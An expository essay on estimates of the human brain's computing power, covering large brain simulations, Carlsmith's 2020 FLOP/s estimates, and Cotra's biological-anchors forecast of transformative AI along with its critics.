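The weights are the part of a neural network most like synapses. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with a quarter as many weights, so the number of connections is a poor guide to ability, even for two similar networks trained with about the same compute.

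### Simulations on the scale of a brain

Other researchers built networks that imitated the brain's cells and their numbers. In 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain project with IBM, using a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. In 2009 he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from rat cortex, which modelled each neuron as hundreds of connected electrical compartments.

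Later in 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. Its neurons were much simpler, with a single compartment each, and their connections followed statistics from real cortex. The table lists the main runs from Modha (2009) and a 2013 test on Japan's K computer, reported in RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013).

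| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 40 per cent of mouse scale, 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 seconds |
| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 seconds |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | About 100 to 1,000 seconds |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |

None of these networks behaved like an animal. Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", but it did produce waves of activity and alternating active and quiet periods that resembled recordings from real brains. On the K computer, the researchers connected the cells at random because they wanted to test the software and the machine, not learn about the brain.

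Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, copying reporters, and called the cat announcement a "scam". His scientific objection was that Modha's simulated neurons left out most of what real ones do. But Modha had told journalists that the project was a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), and the prize he won for it was in high-performance computing.

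The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought Markram's complaint also cast doubt on Blue Brain. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, he wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain. Blue Brain had detailed neurons but no map of how they connect, so its researchers assumed the wiring was largely random. The project also had no clear test of success. It grew into the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain.

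These networks could do so little because they had no way to learn a task, not because the computers were too slow. The cat-scale machine ran at about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, fast enough to do all the arithmetic for AlexNet's training in about 17 minutes. But AlexNet had back-propagation, which gave it a way to find weights that worked for its task. The simulated synapses could also change, but they followed rules for how real synapses behave and were not adjusted to improve at any task. Modha wrote that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. His project was meant to guide the design of new chips, and Blue Brain to study disease as well as intelligence, so neither was a complete failure. Still, their networks' lack of ability counts against the idea that a brain-sized network alone will produce intelligence.

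Simulations have since reached human scale by some measures. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator for networks of 100 trillion synapses, which is at the low end of estimates for the human brain. It also describes an earlier model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors. The earlier model had about 560 synapses per neuron, less than half the number implied by the lowest common estimate for the brain. The paper's account of the field focuses on how efficiently supercomputers can run such models.

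More detailed models are still much smaller. The largest one *CerebroSim* describes covers a mouse's whole cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute that reproduces about 52,000 neurons of the mouse visual cortex and feeds them signals based on what the eye would send.

BAAIWorm simulates *C. elegans* by connecting detailed neuron models to a simulated body that moves in a virtual environment, so researchers can compare its behaviour with a real worm's. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), it includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons.

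## 2020: four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

In September 2020 Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, without necessarily simulating its cells. His background was in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts, though he warned that they were not a representative sample. The project grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

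Carlsmith's four methods all estimate a speed that would be enough for a computer to run a program as capable as a brain, but they don't show how to find that program.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's calculation for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
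| Functional | A network that classifies images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy use | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Comparison with one chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting the work of neurons and synapses

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduces the signals can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main calculation has three steps:

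1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals reach synapses every second.
3. Each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to model, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The low figure in step 3 is a single addition. The high one accounts for how a signal's effect rises and fades as channels in the receiving cell's membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had estimated 40 operations for this, and Carlsmith raised the figure to 100 to allow for other complications.

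A model also has to compute when each neuron fires, which takes about as much computing power as modeling the synapses. The brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a model may have to compute hundreds or thousands of times a second whether each neuron fires. The calculation above counts operations at a synapse only when a signal arrives, about once a second or less.

| Model of a neuron | Updates per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
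|---|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial neural network | 100 | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified model | 1,000 | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, without dendrites | 10,000 | 1.2 million | 10^17 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes a neuron using equations for the flow of ions through its membrane. Carlsmith thought this was more detail than the brain's tasks require and expected many computational neuroscientists to agree.

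Nobody knows how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looked at how much computation several candidate rules would need. A Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it connects, takes perhaps three to five operations per update. Back-propagation would multiply the computation needed to run a network by a small factor. A more elaborate model, designed to stop new memories from overwriting old ones, might multiply it by as much as 30. Some changes are also so slow that they would add little computation. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses form. Carlsmith concluded that 1 to 100 operations per signal would probably cover learning too.

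He expected the brain's other ways of signalling to add little. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a slow chemical messenger. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one calculation each uses only 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Direct electrical connections between neurons are harder to dismiss because they work continuously. A model that has to update them every millisecond would need little extra computing power only if they were about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses.

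The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that idle synapses require no computation. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. At one operation per synapse per millisecond, this would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before adding any of the complications.

The method could also give far too high a figure, as it would for a computer chip that nobody understood. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip, has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip can do. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way. About ten variables can often describe the activity of a network of thousands of neurons, so a model might not need every cell. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones.

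### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work a machine can already do. Carlsmith began with Moravec's estimate of 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, then looked at two newer neural networks that predict the spikes the retina sends out. One was trained on data from salamander retinas and the other on data from primate retinas. Scaled up to a whole human retina, they would need roughly 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

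Part of the gap comes from the choice of task. Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, but the retina also adapts to different light levels and anticipates where a moving object will go. The newer networks are meant to reproduce the spikes themselves, which may take more work than doing the retina's job. The salamander network would need about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells' responses to a small black-and-white image. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, can label ten larger colour photographs a second with half that computing power.

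Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies the estimate of computing power by between 1,000 and a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, weight or energy. This thousandfold range alone makes the result too uncertain to settle much.

For the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes send, Carlsmith's middle estimate works as follows:

1. EfficientNet-B2 needs 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, about the rate at which people can recognise images.
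2. Matching people fully might take 100 times more, because such networks often fail on unfamiliar kinds of picture. That makes 10^12 FLOP/s.
3. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. If it devotes 1 per cent of its capacity to this task, the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain.
4. Scaling up gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

He called the inputs to steps 2 and 3 "very made-up". The share in step 3 may not have a correct value, and he compared estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. He took the result only as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

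### Landauer's principle and the brain's energy

The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling. When a computer adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, nobody can tell from the answer which numbers it added. Landauer's principle holds that erasing information in this way must release a minimum amount of heat:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

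Converting bits into FLOP requires assuming how many bits each operation erases. If each operation erases one bit, the ceiling is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If it erases the eight bits of a low-precision number, the ceiling is about 10^21. Existing designs for multiplying two such numbers erase about 500 bits, which lowers the ceiling to about 10^19.

The brain might exceed the ceiling from Landauer's principle, because in theory a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Most of the experts whose views Carlsmith reports on this point thought it very unlikely that the brain does this, because brain tissue is warm, noisy and wasteful by this standard. A single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing a bit. The brain also uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules per second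 of ATP, the chemical that powers its cells. If each useful operation takes at least one molecule, this gives a ceiling of about 10^20 FLOP/s. This argument is better than the one from Landauer's principle because it uses what biologists know about cells, but it still assumes that one FLOP can replace whatever a molecule of ATP powers.

### Comparing communication

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If evolution and engineers struck a similar balance between communication and computing, the brain should do no more computing than a V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

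AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers instead. It treated each signal through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which gives 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per step, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The two comparisons give results that differ by a factor of at least 100, so the method is little help until somebody establishes which is right. Carlsmith had not checked either comparison and put little weight on them.

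### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent. These judgements leave room for a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two figures. He also gave a median of about 10^15 FLOP/s for one kind of brain-like model, but did not estimate the minimum speed needed.

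He stressed that the right software "may be very hard to create". Training it could take far more computing than running it, so his figures do not give a date for human-level AI.

### How much a single neuron computes

Dendrites are the main challenge to the mechanistic range. They can produce their own spikes, and signals that arrive close together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

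In a 2020 preprint, published in a journal in 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer was enough, which suggests that these receptors account for most of the complexity. The seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

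Carlsmith thought the result interesting but gave it limited weight. The researchers had shown that a network of that size was sufficient, and they expected that a smaller one might also work. They were also matching a simulation's voltage and individual spikes, which may require more precision than the brain's tasks do. The size of the network also doesn't show that a neuron can do whatever the network can. A hurricane, for example, cannot do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. The researchers proposed a direct test, teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure, though Christiano doubted that a neuron could do it.

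Their network also ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it imitated, so much of the biological detail was unnecessary even for predicting one cell's spikes. Nobody knows how much more a better model could leave out.

Amodei argued for a much lower estimate. A dendrite branches like a tree, so each branch combines only its own inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 inputs, using one operation for each, and then applies a curved function that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each combine 100 inputs and apply their own function, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with one function for every input, the total would be only about 11 times higher. But this comparison assumes that the model processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith counts operations only for signals that arrive, so adding 100 functions that run every millisecond could raise his total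 a hundredfold. The tree argument therefore weakens the case for 10^21 but doesn't show that the lower part of Carlsmith's range is high enough.

Some researchers look for extra computation inside the cell, in its proteins or microtubules, and published estimates of this kind reach 10^21 operations per second. These estimates count what the molecules could do without showing that the brain's tasks depend on it, and a cell can do a lot of chemistry just to stay alive. Learning is a more plausible source of extra computation. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that, besides adjusting its synapses, the brain may adjust its ion channels, which are far more numerous.

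### Memory traffic and energy

Storage may be a tighter limit than speed for a model that stores every synapse. At one byte per synapse, Carlsmith's synapse count implies 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. A V100 has about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, so storing the synapses would take about 3,000 to 30,000 of them. Even 3,000 could perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, 300 times his central estimate for the brain.

A computer also has to move data to its processor. A V100 can do 10^14 operations a second but fetch only 10^12 bytes, so it has to use each byte about 100 times to run at full speed. The simplest brain model uses a synapse's weight for a single addition when a signal arrives. With 10^15 signals per second, ten V100s could do the additions, but fetching the weights would take 1,000. The brain largely avoids this traffic because synapses store their weights where they use them. FLOP/s is therefore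 a poor guide to how much hardware one would need, although a program that reused its weights more often would reduce the gap.

The brain also spends most of its energy moving signals. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computing a civilisation could sustain, estimates that about 95 per cent of neural energy goes on communication. A count of arithmetic operations leaves out most of this communication.

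How the brain's energy efficiency compares with a chip's depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A V100 uses 300 watts, and reaching 10^15 FLOP/s takes ten of them, which use 150 times as much power as the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, it is 15,000 times more efficient than the chip. If it does only 10^13, the two are almost level. Both use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the physical minimum for each operation. The V100 uses about a billion times that minimum, and the brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, would use about seven million times.

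### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers have not narrowed the range, and some reuse older figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its figure of 10^15 FLOP/s directly from Carlsmith, so it adds no independent support. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and uses 10^16 only as a unit of measurement, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a human mind.

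*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations each and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, the maximum rate given the pause after each spike. Real neurons fire far less often. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 firings a second, the same formula gives roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, the lower half of his range. The paper's second method gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but it assumes that the brain stores 7.5 × 10^18 bytes, 7,500 times the figure in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

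Estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain vary even more. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cites figures from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. Like Carlsmith's study, it focuses on the computation needed to run the model rather than to fit it to data.

### The estimates against current hardware

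In 2020, a V100 exceeded the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, exceeded the top with 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Nvidia's newer H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so one chip matches his central estimate in speed, though not in memory, and 100 of them reach 10^17 FLOP/s.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* points out that public rankings usually omit AI clusters, so they understate what the largest installations can do. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would have a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 times the top of the mechanistic range and equal to the highest estimate from the retina. But if every neuron needs a network as large as the one Beniaguev and colleagues trained, running one brain in real time would take 20 such data centres.

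## 2020 to 2022: a forecast built on biological anchors

Carlsmith had estimated how fast a computer must be to run a program as capable as a brain. His colleague Ajeya Cotra wanted to predict when one could be built, so she had to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a program and when somebody could afford it. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used biology to estimate the computation. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She pictured it raising world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30.

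A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used to estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI. Cotra used six, because it isn't obvious how much computation "trained" the human brain. Each estimate assumes 2020 methods and two to five years of work on applying them. She dealt with later improvements in methods separately.

### A lifetime and the whole of evolution

The simplest anchor is one human life. Cotra supposed that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. With Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the calculation is:

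10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This was only about ten times the computation that DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an optimistic figure for 2020, that much computation would have cost $10 million.

Cotra thought this was far too low and multiplied it by about 1,000, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. She did so partly because AI programs need much more experience than people do. AlphaStar's training amounted to 400,000 years of play, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Babies also start with abilities that evolution gave them, perhaps including an intuitive understanding of faces and physical objects. She also drew on a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, who advised both her and Carlsmith, which found that human technologies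 tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make than their natural counterparts.

She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used, and lowered the probability of those they could easily have afforded. She reasoned that if such amounts were enough, somebody would already have built transformative AI, or at least something extremely profitable. This raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, and she gave the anchor a probability of only 5 per cent. The market argument is reasonable for AlphaStar's level of computation but weaker for amounts 1,000 times larger. Nobody had yet done a training run that big, and by her own definition researchers might need several years to learn how to use that much computation.

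At the other extreme, Cotra estimated the computation in all animal brains since neurons first appeared. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Later summaries sometimes give a higher figure, such as the 10^45 in Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*.

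Cotra treated the computation performed by animal brains over the course of evolution as close to an upper limit, with a 90 per cent chance that this much or less would be enough to train transformative AI. By her estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computation than all animal brains together perform in one second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. Engineers can also design cleaner tests than survival in the wild, where luck often decides which animals breed.

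### Networks the size of a brain

Cotra put most of her confidence, 65 per cent, in three anchors that start from the brain's speed. They share a formula:

training compute = operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of training examples

The horizon is how much experience a program needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It is a second or less for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be years for running a company. Cotra measured the horizon in the program's own time, in which one second is however long the program takes to handle what a person handles in a second.

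For a horizon in the middle of her range, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra allowed for human designs being somewhat worse than nature's and assumed a program that needs 10^16.
2. She assumed about 30 operations per weight per second, based on existing neural networks. That gives 3 × 10^14 weights, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Her scaling rule for training data was 1,700 × (number of weights)^0.8 examples, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^14.
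4. With a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, the total is 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra used a range of values for each input and got a median of 3 × 10^34. Step 3 was a long extrapolation, since the largest networks at the time had far fewer weights. The later rule of thumb for language models, 20 tokens per weight, would give about nine times as many examples.

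The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. She initially thought it might be a year or more. Transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and back-propagation learns very inefficiently. Researchers might therefore have to train a program to learn well, much as evolution selected animals that learned well. That selection depended on how animals fared over their whole lives, so training might also need months or years of experience to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one.

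But Cotra saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a program for steps that are likely to pay off later, as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A long decision can often be broken into short steps of reasoning. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat human players at a game that typically lasts 20 minutes. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, which would make the horizon very short.

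The remaining anchor is the genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, rather than setting each synapse separately. If researchers could do something similar, a program that does as much computation per second as a brain might have only 750 million adjustable numbers, and would need far fewer training examples.

Cotra was sceptical because such a program would perform millions of operations for each learned number, while ordinary networks perform between one and 100 each time they run. She also checked the idea on a smaller problem, a program that could learn an unfamiliar video game in about an hour. By her usual scaling rule, training it would cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it. By the genome rule, it would cost less than $3 million, which would make it harder to explain why nobody had.

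| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32, with allowances | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many learned numbers as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
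| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | No estimate | 10% |

The probabilities are Cotra's judgements, and she said others might reasonably choose different ones. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, far more than the uncertainty in the brain's speed. The choice of horizon alone changes the estimate by a factor of ten million.

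### From an amount of computation to a date

To find out when a developer could afford these amounts, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises:

- Spending: she expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
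- Price: the cost of a given amount of computation would halve about every two and a half years and level off after falling roughly a millionfold.
- Algorithmic progress: the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years. The total saving could not exceed a factor of between 100 and 100,000, depending on the anchor.

The training compute a developer can afford is its spending multiplied by the computation a dollar buys. Effective compute is that amount multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, which gives the computation needed to achieve the same result with 2020 algorithms. At the fastest of her rates of algorithmic improvement, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year.

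In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. By 2040, spending would be about $180 billion and a dollar would buy 64 times as much, for a total of about 4.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Algorithms would be about 180 times more efficient than in 2025, so effective compute would be about 8 × 10^32 FLOP. This is well above the median compute required for short horizons, but about 35 times less than the median for medium ones.

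If her limits are treated as hard ceilings, the same arithmetic implies that a developer could afford the lifetime anchor's median in about 2029, the short-horizon median in about 2037, the genome and medium-horizon medians in the mid-2040s, and the long-horizon median in the early 2060s. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* extrapolated training compute, assuming no algorithmic progress, and estimated that it would pass the lowest anchor around August 2030 and the highest in 2072.

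Cotra weighted the whole range for each anchor by that anchor's probability, then combined them. This gave about an 8 per cent chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked for comments and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", which may be why summaries disagree. Epoch AI's summary, for instance, gives short horizons a probability of 15 per cent and long horizons 20 per cent.

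The estimate of the brain's speed mattered less than the choice of horizon. A faster brain implies a program with more weights, which needs more training examples, so a tenfold change in the brain estimate changes training compute about 60-fold. By the arithmetic above, a brain estimate ten times lower would bring the medium-horizon date forward by about five years. An estimate ten times higher would delay it by about 13 years, because by then spending and algorithmic progress would have reached her limits. Moving from a short horizon to a long one would delay the date by about 25 years.

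### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the forecast. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image-recognition networks, published between 2012 and 2019, until each was as accurate as AlexNet had been in 2012, and compared how much computation each used. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times less than AlexNet. Across the six networks, the computation required halved about every 16 months.

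Cotra assumed slower progress than this, with a halving time of two to three and a half years. She argued that researchers improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined test because they can work on it directly, whereas nobody could yet test methods on transformative AI. Transformative AI might also require progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. Christiano read an older survey of six areas of computing as suggesting halving times of 13 to 36 months, which fits her figure moderately well.

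But one could just as easily argue for a faster rate. Matching the accuracy of 2012 is easy for later networks, and methods may improve faster on problems that are still hard. Hernandez and Brown had also found much faster progress in translation. Cotra was trying to predict progress in systems that would do far more than label photographs, so the image figure was not clearly the better starting point.

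### The move to 2040

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that by 2022 Cotra had moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it could not do most other jobs. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice, and she had seen language models keep improving as they grew. But she was slightly less confident than before that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which favored a later date.

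A lower bar and shorter horizons both reduce the computation required, the input to which her forecast was most sensitive. Going from the medium-horizon median to the short-horizon median alone moves the forecast about seven years earlier.

Hadshar and her colleagues compared Cotra's growth assumptions with those of participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants expected much slower growth in spending and a slower fall in prices, but slightly faster algorithmic progress. Using their figures in Cotra's calculation, with her anchors unchanged, moved the median to about 2090. The forecast therefore depended on business questions, such as how much a company would pay for chips, as well as on assumptions about brains.

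### Does AI need to compute as brains do?

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in an essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review of the dispute, sets out Yudkowsky's reasoning. Machines often use quite different amounts of resources from animals that do the same job, because they work differently. Cars do not move by contracting leg muscles, and aeroplanes do not flap their wings. The computation AI needs depends on its algorithm, so figures for a brain or for evolution are little use unless we know how that algorithm compares with theirs.

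Yudkowsky also expected new methods to matter more than Cotra allowed. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had plenty of time and motivation to find better ones first. He thought Moravec's mistake was to count the computation needed to run a mind but not the computation needed to train it. He thought training would need an amount between that used by evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that used in childhood, when an intelligent learner gets as much as possible out of its experience. Progress in AI would move the amount from the first towards the second.

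Cotra had anticipated part of this objection. Christiano had tried to measure how much human designs differ from nature's by comparing technologies with their natural counterparts. His comparison suggested that human designs typically use ten to 1,000 times more energy to run. Cotra made a tenfold allowance for the program's speed and a much larger one for training, with wide ranges on either side. This answers the example of cars and legs better than assuming that machines resemble animals. But a brief comparison of physical devices is weak evidence about algorithms, which may differ in efficiency by far more.

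In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, had called the forecast the most informative one he knew. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had not made. She had asked when somebody could afford to train one enormous network with roughly existing methods, without claiming that transformative AI would arrive that way. A cleverer method would only bring the date forward, so the calculation is a better guide to how late AI might come than to exactly when. Karnofsky made this point in the title of *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out.

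Cotra similarly thought her method gave too low a probability of transformative AI by dates far in the future, because researchers would probably have found other routes to it by then. She thought the probability for the next few years was too high, because the method did not account for unforeseen obstacles such as regulation.

Karnofsky's defence works against people who were sure that transformative AI was centuries away, but in making it he concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky. If better methods are likely to turn up first, 2050 is closer to a late date than to a best guess, yet Cotra had presented it as her median. The bound isn't firm either, because it depends on decades of rising spending and falling prices.

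Both sides also relied on guesses about future methods. Yudkowsky's range, from childhood to evolution, is as wide as Cotra's, and he gave no way to calculate where in that range a new method would fall. He therefore had no method for finding the year, though he had a good reason to expect AI before the 2050s.

### Moore's law and fixed inputs

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger on AI, argued that the forecast mostly restated Moore's law, the tendency for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford even an absurd amount of it, such as enough to rerun evolution, and the elaborate work on anchors would add little. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's calculation was useful because it showed what date followed from her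 assumptions.

Cotra's inputs partly support Nostalgebraist. If the price of computation stopped falling in 2025 while spending kept growing and algorithms kept improving at her rates, the short-horizon median would still become affordable in the early 2040s. But the medium-horizon median would remain unaffordable for the rest of the century, because she capped both spending and algorithmic progress. The forecast would therefore have been much later without cheaper chips, though whether they were needed depended on the size of the training run.

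Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had put her effort into the wrong parts. She devoted most of the report to the anchors but based most of her estimate of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made a related criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He thought the forecast was overconfident because Cotra used wide ranges for the anchors but single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. This left out the uncertainty in those values and the possibility that they would change over time. Matthew Barnett had the same main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

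This was a sound criticism of the method, because growth rates compound. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year instead of every two years, with no limit, the medium-horizon median would become affordable in about 2039 instead of 2044. The inputs can also all be wrong in the same direction. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast, and a spreadsheet in which readers could change the values. But scenarios do not show how likely each one is, so her headline probabilities for the 2030s were still too precise.

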